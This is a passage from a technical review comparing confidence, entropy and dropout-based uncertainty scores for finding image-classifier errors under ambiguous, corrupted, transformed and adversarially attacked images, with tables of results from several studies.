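But mutual information also ranks A behind C. If the average probabilities are accurate, the model is wrong on half of all images like A and on only 3% of images like C. Mutual information therefore ranks ambiguous images last, although the model often misclassifies them. It doesn't matter to a tester looking for errors whether an error comes from an ambiguous image or from a poorly trained model. The argument for confidence in a single pass also applies here. If p̄ is accurate, no measure of disagreement can rank errors better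 than the largest value in p̄.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) gives some evidence of this. It describes a program that generates images between two classes, such as a digit that could be a 3 or an 8. Networks trained partly on such images classified about half of the new ones correctly, 53% for digits and 51% for clothing. The study then measured how well each score separated these and other unusual images from ordinary ones. The figures are AUROC for digits and then clothing:

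| Score | Ambiguous images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.78, 0.71 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.80, 0.74 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.87, 0.73 | 0.81, 0.78 |
| Dropout, variation ratio | 0.79, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.66 |

Mutual information was clearly worse than confidence on ambiguous images and somewhat better on corrupted ones. However, the experiment measured how well the scores detect unusual images, not errors, so the result for corrupted images shows only that mutual information helps to recognise corruption.

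### Why softmax variance resembles mutual information

Several early studies used softmax variance simply because it worked. Smith and Gal offer an explanation. Mutual information can be written as a sum over classes, where each class contributes

(mean of p log p over the passes) − p̄ log p̄.

When p is close to 1, log p is approximately p − 1. Substituting this into the mutual information gives (mean of p² − mean of p) − (p̄² − p̄) for each class. The mean of p is p̄, so those terms cancel, leaving the mean of p² minus p̄², which is the variance of p. The leading term of mutual information is therefore the sum of the class variances. Softmax variance is that sum divided by the number of classes, so it ranks images in the same order as the leading term.

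The weak point is that p − 1 is a bad approximation for small probabilities. At p = 0.01, log p is −4.6 and p − 1 is −0.99. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, instead expand the entropy around the average probabilities and get

mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (variance of class i) / p̄_i.

For image C, the exact value is 0.0075. Toure and Stephens's formula gives 0.0069, while the sum of variances gives 0.0008, about a ninth of the exact value. For image B, both approximations give 0.48 instead of 0.637. Such expansions work best when the passes nearly agree, as Toure and Stephens acknowledge, but the score matters most for images on which the passes disagree.

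Plain variance thus understates disagreement about unlikely classes. If a class has an average probability of 0.01, its variance cannot exceed about 0.01, however much the passes disagree. This seems to make little difference to the ranking in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) compared mutual information with the standard deviation across dropout passes and found Kendall correlations of 0.85 to 0.98. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.85 means that the two rankings put 92.5% of pairs in the same order. The data were genomic, so the agreement on images could differ.

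Toure and Stephens's formula also gives each class its own share of the disagreement, so a tester can look for the most dangerous errors first. They tested this on about 40,000 retinal photographs, using 30 passes through a Bayesian network that samples its weights directly instead of using dropout. They measured the proportion of severe cases that the model accepted and wrongly called safe. Ranking by the severe classes' shares of the disagreement reduced this proportion by 34.7% compared with ranking by ordinary mutual information.

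### Interpolated and attacked images

Smith and Gal wanted a score that is high on images unlike the training data and low on images that are merely ambiguous. To test scores for this, they blended pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Blending the pixels gives a double exposure that does not look like a real digit. The second way uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. Blending those numbers gives a plausible digit that could belong to either class.

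They computed the scores at the halfway point for 3,000 pairs. Predictive entropy did not separate the two kinds of blend, because both were ambiguous. Mutual information was high for the double exposures and low for the plausible digits. They wanted this for detecting attacks, but it is a drawback for a tester, who would probably find many errors among the plausible digits.

They also mapped the scores over a two-dimensional space of generated digits and found "holes", regions far from any training data where the network was still confident. The network confidently classified one image from a hole as a 2, although the image was meaningless to a person. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes. Dropout scores can therefore miss confident errors for the same reason that scores from a single pass do.

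Their last experiment used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network that others had trained on ImageNet, added dropout and a new final layer, and ran 20 passes per image. They then measured how well each score separated attacked images from a mixture of ordinary and noisy ones. These are the AUROC figures for the smaller of two perturbation budgets:

| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
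|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Fast gradient method | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |

The first two attacks change the image in many small steps, and the third changes it in one. An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images tended to get lower uncertainty scores than ordinary ones. Entropy's AUROC was below 0.5 for all three attacks, and far below for the first two on the dropout network. With only two classes, confidence, margin and Gini impurity rank images in the same order as entropy, so their AUROCs would have been equally low.

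Smith and Gal's results on the basic iterative method are the strongest evidence for mutual information. When they counted only successful attacks, mutual information had an AUROC of 0.733, against 0.062 for predictive entropy. A tester who labelled the highest-entropy images first would have labelled nearly all the ordinary images before reaching the successful attacks. However, the experiment measured attack detection rather than error detection, and mutual information did no better than chance on successful fast gradient attacks, with an AUROC of 0.497.

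Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the average entropy of the individual passes is never negative. An attack that makes the average probabilities nearly certain therefore also forces mutual information close to zero.

### An early test for selecting images

In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) tested dropout on a tester's practical task of choosing images that the model misclassifies. They ran three networks on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes, and two other networks on CIFAR-10, for a total of eight combinations. They computed each dropout score from 50 passes.

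They compared plain confidence with three dropout scores. The first was softmax variance. The second, weighted variance, divides the variance by the confidence, which raises the scores of less confident images relative to the others. The third, which they call KL, counts how many passes predict each class and measures how far these counts are from an even split. A low value means high uncertainty. Like the variation ratio, KL ignores the probabilities.

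Ma and colleagues measured each score by its Kendall correlation with a yes-or-no label for whether the network was wrong. On real images, the better scores reached about 0.3. This sounds weak, but the measure has a low ceiling when errors are rare. Their figures fit tau-b, the usual version of Kendall's correlation. For an error rate e and a score without ties, it works out as

tau-b = (2 × AUROC − 1) × √(2e(1 − e)).

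A perfect ranking would therefore reach only 0.38 with 8% errors. The table adds this ceiling, calculated from each network's accuracy, to their results on real images:

| Network and data | Error rate | Ceiling without ties | Confidence | Variance | Weighted variance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.5% | 0.17 | 0.280 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.356 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.14 | 0.208 | 0.126 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
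| WLeNet, MNIST | 0.4% | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.277 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 10.7% | 0.44 | 0.352 | 0.322 | 0.334 | 0.411 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 10.0% | 0.42 | 0.337 | 0.278 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 0.36 | 0.313 | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.416 |
| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 8.0% | 0.38 | 0.365 | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.340 |
| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 9.2% | 0.41 | 0.339 | 0.334 | 0.337 | 0.437 |

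Confidence had a higher correlation than variance in all eight cases, and KL had a higher correlation than confidence in five. Ma and colleagues concluded that KL and confidence were the best scores on real data.

KL's lead is doubtful, however. In four of those five cases, its correlation is higher than a perfect ranking without ties could achieve. This is probably because all 50 passes predict the same class for most images, so those images all get the same KL value. Tau-b leaves tied pairs out of part of its denominator, so ties can raise the correlation without helping a tester, who still has to put the tied images in some order. Confidence also exceeds that ceiling on MNIST, probably because many values round to exactly 1. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 give a cleaner comparison because neither confidence nor variance exceeds the ceiling there. Confidence still has the higher correlation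 in all five cases on those datasets, though only barely on NetInNet. For LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, the correlations convert to an AUROC of about 0.90 for confidence and 0.83 for variance.

Rounding can also make confidence a worse score for finding misclassified images. Jaeger and colleagues found that storing probabilities in the usual 32-bit format rounded many high confidences to the same value. On one CIFAR-10 model, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.859 to 0.949. A study that uses 32 bits can therefore make dropout look better than it is.

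### Adding attacked images

Ma and colleagues next added attacked images to the test sets, using five attack algorithms one at a time. Four of the attacks produced 10,000 images each, which doubled the test set. The fifth, the Carlini-Wagner attack, was so slow that they made only 1,000 images with it. The network misclassified all the added images.

Correlations rose to about 0.6. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar noise in attacked images, which makes the network less confident. But the error rate also rose to about half in the doubled sets, which raised the maximum possible correlation to 0.71. A ranking with an AUROC of 0.90 has a correlation of 0.31 at an error rate of 8% and 0.57 at 50%, so most of the rise could come from the error rate alone.

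Confidence was the best score overall on these mixtures, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.78. Dropout did particularly badly on VGG10. On images from DeepFool, an attack that looks for a small change just big enough to cause an error, the correlation was 0.705 for confidence and 0.402 for dropout variance. Ma and colleagues had to add dropout layers to networks trained without them, including VGG, which may have contributed to the gap.

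A score can do well on a mixture like this just by recognising attacked images, since all of them are misclassified. Ma and colleagues noticed this and ran a harder test. An attack changes an image step by step, and the network still classifies most of the intermediate versions correctly. They saved these intermediate versions for 600 images under two attacks and checked which scores could separate them from the final, misclassified versions.

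Confidence was the best of all the scores they tested in 13 of 16 cases. The differences were largest for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which makes especially small changes:

| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Confidence | Variance | Weighted variance | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG10 | 0.503 | 0.060 | 0.153 | 0.061 |
| NetInNet | 0.456 | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.138 |

Variance and KL were almost useless on VGG10. Ma and colleagues suggest that scores such as KL respond strongly to the noise an attack adds, whether or not the attack has succeeded yet. When every image in the set has been attacked, this response no longer helps find errors.

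### Where combining the scores helped

Dividing variance by confidence raised its correlation with errors in every test. But this weighted variance still did worse than confidence alone on all eight sets of real images, so much of the improvement may come from including confidence.

Combining scores was more useful for choosing training images. Ma and colleagues trained each network on 10,000 images, then repeatedly added the 5,000 most uncertain remaining images and retrained from scratch until none were left. They used variance or KL as the main score and broke ties by confidence. This improved accuracy slightly faster than the dropout scores alone for five of the eight pairs of network and dataset. The best scores improved accuracy up to twice as fast as random selection.

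It makes sense that disagreement between passes would be more useful than confidence for choosing training images, because a label can resolve that disagreement. The network learns little from a label for an ambiguous image, even one it misclassified. A team might therefore reasonably use confidence to find errors and a dropout score to choose which images to train on.

### Better predictions or better rankings?

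Jaeger and colleagues later compared the dropout scores with plain confidence in a much larger benchmark, also with 50 passes. Their results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 separate the effect of training with dropout from the effect of leaving it on afterwards, because they trained the network with dropout for both scores. The corrupted images cover 15 types of damage, such as blur and noise, at five strengths.

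| Score | AUROC, ordinary images | AUROC, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.937 | 0.865 |
| Dropout, confidence from averaged probabilities | 0.941 | 0.866 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.937 | 0.866 |
| Dropout, average entropy | 0.936 | 0.868 |
| Dropout, mutual information | 0.933 | 0.845 |

Averaging 50 passes barely changed how well confidence ranked errors, but it raised accuracy on corrupted images from 72.8% to 75.0%. AURC, which depends on both accuracy and ranking, improved from 0.0930 to 0.0814. Nearly all of that gain must have come from more accurate predictions. This is a good reason to deploy the averaged model, but it doesn't help someone find the errors of a model already in use.

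Mutual information was the weakest score on both sets. In theory, it should do relatively better on shifted data, where the model lacks knowledge, and average entropy should do better on ordinary data. Jaeger and colleagues did not find this pattern under shift across their datasets, and concluded that the scores do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

### More passes, or whole layers

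When dropout ranks errors badly, the cause may be too few passes. Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, tested this with a network that recognises human actions from the positions of body joints. They trained it on three-dimensional studio recordings, and its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 1.6% when they ran it on two-dimensional poses from gym videos. The error rate among accepted predictions stayed near 100% at every coverage, whether they used 5, 10, 20 or 30 passes.

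Khanal and Zhou call this a structural limitation. The gym data fell in regions where the network was confident, so switching off neurons did not produce disagreement between passes. These regions resemble the holes that Smith and Gal found. Dropout was also worse than plain confidence at telling gym data from studio data, with an AUROC of 0.811 against 0.943.

The flat curves are weaker evidence than they look, because there were almost no correct predictions to separate from the errors. At 1.6% accuracy, even a perfect ranking would leave an error rate of 96.8% in the more confident half, compared with 98.4% for a random ranking. Dropout's error rate in that half was 99.4%, which would be worse than random at that accuracy. But Khanal and Zhou also report accuracy below 1% for their dropout runs, in which case 99.4% would be close to random. The experiment shows that extra passes did not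 help once the model had failed, but it provides little evidence about moderate blur or rotation, where the model still classifies many images correctly.

Repeated passes can also switch off whole blocks of a network. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (Müller, Rögelein and Stache, 2026) skips some of these blocks at random. A skipped block passes on its input unchanged, so the network is effectively shallower for that pass. As in Monte Carlo dropout, the method repeats this with new random choices, averages the outputs and computes the entropy.

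They tested the method on object detection, where a model has to locate objects as well as classify them. They ranked detections by uncertainty and measured the average accuracy of the remaining detections as they removed the most uncertain ones. Higher is better:

| Detector | Dropout | Stochastic depth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.680 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.668 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | 0.726 | 0.784 |

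Stochastic depth ranked errors better for all three detectors but slightly reduced detection accuracy. However, this comparison used each method's best settings, which also differed in other ways, including the confidence below which the detector discards an object. When Müller and colleagues averaged over many workable settings, stochastic depth still ranked errors better on YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, but slightly worse on Faster R-CNN.

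The two methods gave nearly identical results on shifted images such as sketches and tattoos. Detection accuracy fell sharply, but entropy rose only a little. Müller and colleagues did not report how well either method ranked errors on those images. Stochastic depth works only in networks with residual blocks, and Müller and colleagues had to retrain their detectors for 12 to 20 rounds with random skipping.

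The computation both methods need is proportional to the number of passes. Plain confidence needs one pass per image, Smith and Gal used 20, and Ma and colleagues and Jaeger and colleagues used 50, which comes to 500,000 passes for a test set of 10,000. Müller and colleagues found that going from 5 passes to 20 had only a minor effect, so a tester could probably start with a few. A factor of 20 or 50 matters a lot in a system that has to respond immediately, but much less to a tester, for whom labels are usually the main expense. Repeated passes also take less computation if dropout is only in the last layers, as in Smith and Gal's network for cats and dogs, because the earlier layers give the same output every time and only have to run once per image.

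## Rotation, blur and other image transformations

Geometric transformations, such as rotation, flipping and translation (sliding the picture sideways or up), move the contents of a picture. Other transformations alter its pixel values. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, noise adds random amounts to them, and simulated fog or snow hides part of the scene. Blur and noise destroy some of the detail the network relies on, while rotation keeps nearly all of it but in an arrangement that may not appear in the network's training images.

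Small geometric changes can cause many errors. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) reports that one model classified only 59.7% of MNIST digits correctly after the images were shifted right by three pixels, about a tenth of their width.

### Corrupted benchmark sets and severity levels

Most studies use ready-made sets of transformed test images. MNIST-C, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are corrupted versions of the ordinary sets with the same names. The last two share 15 standard types of change, in four families:

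| Family | Types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type has five severity levels, from 1 (mild) to 5 (severe). The designers set the levels separately for each type, so fog and noise at severity 3 may not be equally hard. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) tests a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images with all 15 types at severities 1, 3 and 5. The model's error rate ranged from 24.7% for brightness at severity 1 to 93.0% for impulse noise at severity 5.

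None of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C is a rotation or a translation. The closest is the elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the image. Average results on these datasets therefore give little information about how an uncertainty score performs when the camera is tilted. MNIST-C does include rotated and translated digits.

### How the logits change

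If a network classifies a picture as a cat, with the cat logit 4 above the dog logit, a transformation can change the prediction to "dog" only if the dog logit gains at least 4 on the cat logit. More generally, Kalita and Singh prove that the predicted class can change only if the original logit margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of changes in all the logits. The example reaches this limit when the cat logit falls by 2 and the dog logit rises by 2, because the vector's length is then √8, and √2 times √8 is 4.

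The confidence of the new error depends on the wrong class's lead, which is its gain minus the original margin. With an original margin of 4 and only two classes, if dog gains 5, it leads by 1 and its confidence is 0.73. If it gains 12, it leads by 8 and its confidence is 0.9997, which puts this error near the back of the queue for labelling, while the less confident one is near the front.

A mild transformation tends to cause errors on images that were already close to a boundary between classes, and most of these errors have small margins. A stronger transformation can move images well past the boundary and produce confident errors.

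Correct predictions lose margin too. If the dog logit rises by only 3.5 on another cat picture, the network still predicts "cat", but with a confidence of 0.62. This correct prediction therefore ranks as more uncertain than the error with confidence 0.73.

Shrinking all the logits equally would do much less harm. If blur halved every logit, this would be the same as applying a temperature of 2. No prediction would change, and the ranking would change only as much as it does under temperature scaling. The harm comes from uneven shrinkage. For example, blur might remove the fine texture that identifies one animal but leave the outline that makes another animal look like the wrong class.

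### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar images

A network's softmax confidence often falls on images unlike its training data, although nothing in the softmax formula makes this happen. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) set out to explain why in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*.

The network converts the image into a list of numbers, the features, which its final layer takes as input. Each class has its own list of weights, and its logit is the length of the feature vector times the length of the weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus a constant term that was small in the trained networks examined. The length of the feature vector measures how strongly the image shows the features the network learned to detect, while the angle measures how familiar their combination is.

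Pearce and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the classes' weight vectors are evenly spaced and that all the losing classes are equally far away. With K classes, feature strength s and cosine c for the predicted class,

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(c + 1/(K − 1)))).

For ten classes, this gives:

| Strength s | Cosine c | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
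| 5 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

Unfamiliar images tend to lower both quantities. A filter in a convolutional network responds most strongly when a patch of the image matches the filter's pattern. An unfamiliar image contains fewer matches, and these rarely occur in the usual combinations.

To test this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels, then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently all had digit-like features. In another experiment, they fixed the final weights in various arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three digits. Every arrangement gave about 99.5% accuracy, but the network recognised clothing as unfamiliar well only when the final weights were evenly spaced or were learned during training.

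Blur probably works partly by reducing feature strength, since filters that detect sharp edges respond less to soft ones. In the simplified formula, reducing strength alone lowers confidence without changing the predicted class, so blur can cause new errors only if it also changes the features' direction.

Increasing an image's brightness can raise confidence instead of lowering it. In ReLU networks, a common type, multiplying all the pixel values by a large number also multiplies the features, which raises confidence. Pearce and colleagues consider this a minor problem for ordinary images because pixel values have a maximum. This is still a reason to doubt that every transformation lowers confidence.

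### When confidence stays high

They also measured how often the mechanism fails by training a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets, including MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and using the other four as unfamiliar images. Confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.877, and entropy with 0.884. A third score, which estimated how common an image's features were in the training data, reached 0.926.

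These figures divide entropy's shortfall of 0.116 into two parts. The feature-based score recovered 0.042. Pearce and colleagues attribute this part to extrapolation, where an image's features fall outside the training data but in a region where the softmax is confident. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar image gets practically the same features as a familiar one. Overlap cost only 0.005 on MNIST, but 0.107 on CIFAR-10 and 0.175 on CIFAR-100. (Their table prints 0.7% for CIFAR-10, but the AUROC of 89.3% beside it leaves 10.7%.)

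The experiment tested detection of images from other datasets, not detection of errors. Pearce and colleagues warn that confidence may work less well on other kinds of unfamiliar data. Feature overlap matters just as much for detecting errors. If a rotated sandal has the same features as an ordinary trainer, it also has the same logits, so no formula applied to the class probabilities can give the misclassified sandal a higher uncertainty score than the correctly classified trainer.

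Pretraining may reduce the overlap. Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.990 for a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other datasets, including ones of satellite images, pets and flowers. These datasets may also be easier to tell apart, so pretraining might not account for the whole difference.

### The 2022 comparison on corrupted test sets

Weiss and Tonella compared the scores on four classification tasks: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDb, a set of film reviews that a model labels positive or negative. Each task had an ordinary test set and a corrupted one. They trained 100 models per task because randomness in training can affect the results. The rankings come from these 400 models, out of 32,200 in the study. The other 31,800 appear to be models they retrained on data chosen by each method, since their design requires exactly that number.

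They used the existing MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C, and made their own corrupted version of Fashion-MNIST. Besides noise and blur, it includes rotations and flips, because nearly all the original clothing pictures have the same orientation. They did not publish separate results for each transformation. Half the images in each corrupted test set are ordinary ones, so "mixed" is a more accurate name.

Their "prediction-confidence score" is the margin. For dropout, they ran 200 passes and used the variation ratio. These are the average APFDs for the image tasks:

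| Score | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, mixed | Fashion, ordinary | Fashion, mixed | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.864 | 0.723 | 0.708 | 0.688 |
| Margin | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.863 | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.685 |
| Entropy | 0.982 | 0.873 | 0.860 | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.690 |
| Gini impurity | 0.982 | 0.878 | 0.864 | 0.724 | 0.709 | 0.689 |
| Dropout | 0.974 | 0.906 | 0.837 | 0.731 | – | – |

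As expected from the algebra for a two-class task, the four single-pass scores had identical APFDs on the film reviews, 0.735 on ordinary text and 0.689 on the mixed set. Dropout did much worse, with 0.604 and 0.566.

APFD falls on every mixed set, but part of the fall comes from the higher error rate. The study also gives the models' accuracies, which allow an approximate conversion to AUROC:

| Test set | Error rate | APFD of confidence | Approximate AUROC |
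|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.9% | 0.982 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, mixed | 6.3% | 0.881 | 0.91 |
| Fashion, ordinary | 9.9% | 0.864 | 0.90 |
| Fashion, mixed | 27.8% | 0.723 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 30.8% | 0.708 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, mixed | 35.3% | 0.688 | 0.79 |

Confidence was clearly worse at ranking errors on the mixed digit and Fashion-MNIST sets, but hardly any worse on the mixed CIFAR-10 set. The CIFAR-10 models were weak to begin with, and corruption added relatively few errors. The ranking worsened most on Fashion-MNIST, the set with the extra rotations and flips. This fits the idea that geometric changes cause confident errors, but there are no separate results for each type of transformation, so noise or blur could equally be responsible.

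Dropout was the worst of the five scores on ordinary digits and clothing but the best on the mixed sets. Its lead there may come partly from recognising corrupted images. The corrupted half of the mixed MNIST set contains about 93% of the errors, so a score can do well by ranking that half as the most uncertain. On CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found practically no advantage for dropout when every image was corrupted. Dropout also took 221 seconds to rank the digits, compared with about one second for the other scores.

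Weiss and Tonella used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether one method consistently beat another across paired results. They corrected for multiple comparisons across all 741 pairs of their 39 methods. Gini impurity, confidence and entropy did not differ significantly, and the effect sizes were negligible. However, the tests seem to combine the tasks, so opposite differences on different tasks could cancel out. For example, entropy had the lowest APFD of the four single-pass scores on mixed MNIST and the highest on the other two mixed image sets.

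These three scores beat the 24 neuron-coverage methods and the 10 methods based on surprise, with large effect sizes. Most coverage methods were close to random, and one scored only 0.298 on mixed MNIST. The best surprise method compares an image's distance from its predicted class with its distance from other classes. It scored 0.715 on mixed Fashion-MNIST, close to the 0.723 for confidence, but took over 17 minutes to rank the digits.

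The scores were less useful for choosing training images. On mixed Fashion-MNIST, retraining on a random selection raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2%. Selecting images by confidence added another 1.4 percentage points, and selecting by dropout added 1.5.

Gini's APFD on MNIST was about eight points lower with corrupted images than with the attacked images used in the original study, which suggests that the corrupted images were harder to rank. Weiss and Tonella put the difference at more than ten points, comparing 87.8% with the figure of over 98% that Feng and colleagues reported in the original study. But Feng and colleagues had rescaled their figure, and rescaling 87.8% in the same way gives about 90%.

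### Results by type of corruption

*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that confidence ranked an ImageNet classifier's errors with an AUROC of 0.857 under noise, 0.849 under blur, 0.863 under weather effects and 0.853 under digital changes. Confidence was therefore about equally useful for all four families of transformation. The energy score, which is calculated from the overall size of the logits, did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.747 and 0.770.

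These averages could mask poor results for particular types or severities of transformation, and Kalita and Singh found signs of this under noise. They applied six mild changes to each image, including a small rotation and some blur, and measured how stable the prediction was. On clean images, this stability was worse than confidence at detecting errors. Under CIFAR-10-C noise, it was better than the logit margin, and its advantage grew as the model became more overconfident. So noise produces some errors that the output probabilities don't reveal. Stability did not have this advantage under other kinds of shift.

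*RAT* (2025) covers all 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. It ranks images by robust radius, an estimate of how much an image can change before the model's prediction changes. This score detected errors better than the baselines on every type, so better rankings are probably possible for corruptions other than noise.

Ranking images by uncertainty saves fewer labels as the error rate rises. Movahhedrad and colleagues measured a 93.0% error rate under severe impulse noise. At that rate, 100 randomly chosen images would include about 93 errors, and a perfect ranking could add only seven. At an error rate of 24.7%, a perfect ranking could find about four times as many errors as random selection. Uncertainty scores are therefore most useful for mild and moderate corruption. Under severe corruption, a small random sample is enough to show that the model has failed.

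There is less evidence on geometric changes. The toy experiments in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* produced overconfident errors under rotation, shear and translation, but they used two-dimensional points, so the results may not carry over to photographs. A tester who expects tilted images should check the scores on labelled rotated images instead of relying on ImageNet-C results.

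### Mixing types changes the AUROC

Real batches often contain several kinds of transformation, and the mix affects the measured AUROC. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of images from the two types on which the ResNet-50 has its lowest and highest error rates, 24.7% and 93.0%. A score that only recognised impulse noise, the harder type, and ordered the images at random within each type would have an AUROC of 0.85 on the whole batch but 0.5 within either type.

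The score would help someone labeling that batch, because most of the errors are in the noisy half. But as with Ma and colleagues' mixtures of clean and attacked images, the high AUROC does not mean the score can find errors among images of the same type.

Mixing image types can also lower the AUROC of a score that ranks images well within each type. Movahhedrad and colleagues describe a score that orders images perfectly within each type but ranks all images of one type above all images of another. If there are two equally common types and half the predictions for each are wrong, its AUROC is 0.75. Half of all pairs of an error and a correct prediction come from different types, and the score orders only half of those pairs correctly.

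They then tested whether the better of two scores stays better under any mix of the four families. They compared confidence, entropy, the logit margin and the energy score in pairs at three severities, for 18 comparisons. In 15 of these, one score did better in all four families on a first set of images, and the same score did better under every possible mix of the families on a second set.

The results were less stable when all 15 types were treated separately. In 14 comparisons, one score won on every type. On the second set of images, that score was confirmed to win under every mix of types in 10 of the 14 comparisons, and three remained undecided. In the remaining comparison, between the logit margin and the energy score at severity 5, the score that had won on every type lost by at least 0.05 under one mix. The second set consisted of corrupted versions of only 342 photographs, and there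 was only one classifier, so other models could behave differently.

### Shift detection measures something else

Some results on CIFAR-10-C improve with severity, which could suggest that uncertainty scores work better on badly damaged images. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, report such figures. They compare a network trained in the usual way with one trained by their own method, DAPPr, and average over 19 types of corruption. The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100:

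| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 56.4 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| DAPPr | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 79.7 |

These figures measure how well uncertainty separates corrupted images from clean ones, not how well it separates errors from correct predictions. Corrupted images naturally become easier to distinguish as the corruption increases.

In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, one model detected noisy MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.934 but classified only 47.9% of them correctly.

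### An unstable result from internal activations

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan J (2026) trained a second network to recognise a ResNet-50's errors from its internal activations. The training data included images rotated by up to 15 degrees, shifted by up to 10% or covered in noise. But the test used only ordinary CIFAR-10 images, so it does not show how well the method detects errors on transformed ones.

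The average AUROC was 0.790, with a standard deviation of 0.253 over three training runs. The individual results were 0.909, 0.500 and 0.962, so one run did no better than chance. With so few runs and such a large spread, the average is a very poor predictor of a fourth run's result.

The comparison with confidence is also doubtful. Arunan J reports an AUROC of 0.505 for confidence, although the classifier was 94% accurate. On the same dataset, with networks of similar accuracy, Gogulapati obtained 0.923 and Jaeger and colleagues obtained 0.937. A baseline this close to chance suggests a problem with the test, such as an error in the labels or in the calculation of the scores.

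The proposed explanation is "spectral drift", a change in the frequency content of the activations from one layer to the next. Average drift was 6.99 for errors and 6.86 for correct predictions, with standard deviations of about 1. The reported effect size of 0.16 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.55 if both groups are normally distributed. In one run, removing the component that measures frequency content raised the detector's AUROC from 0.909 to 0.958.

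### The choice of score and the choice of model

In Weiss and Tonella's averages, the largest APFD gap between any two of the four single-pass scores on a mixed image set was 0.013 on MNIST (between margin and entropy), 0.007 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.006 on CIFAR-10. The study doesn't give the spread across the 100 models, so we can't tell whether these gaps are larger than the differences between trained models.

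Pearce and colleagues measured the detection of unfamiliar images, but their results give a rough idea of how much AUROC varies between networks. On CIFAR-10, confidence and entropy differed by 0.003 in AUROC. The standard deviation between networks, calculated from the standard error over five runs, was about 0.025, or eight times that difference. On CIFAR-100, the two scores differed by 0.020, and the standard deviation was only about 0.011. The difference between scores can therefore be larger or smaller than the variation between networks with the same design.

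The choice of score can matter much more when a model's probabilities have a specific flaw. On clean images, Cattelan and Silva found that the AUROC gap between entropy and the logit margin on EfficientNet-V2-XL was nearly twice the gap in confidence between that model and VGG16.

A small gap between two scores can also be real even if results vary more than that from one trained model to another. All the scores use the same network's outputs, so a poor training run tends to make them all perform worse together. A tester usually has only one model to check and can choose only the score. On mixed MNIST, using margin instead of entropy moved the average misclassified image about 270 places forward in a queue of 20,000, with no extra computation.

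## Adversarial attacks and their strength

Unlike rotation or blur, an adversarial attack uses the model to compute which direction to move an image's logits, so a change that people barely notice can move them a long way. As with transformations, predictions for misclassified images are uncertain just past the boundary between two classes and confident far past it. The attack's strength therefore largely determines how early these images appear when sorted from most to least uncertain.

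### What the attacks optimise

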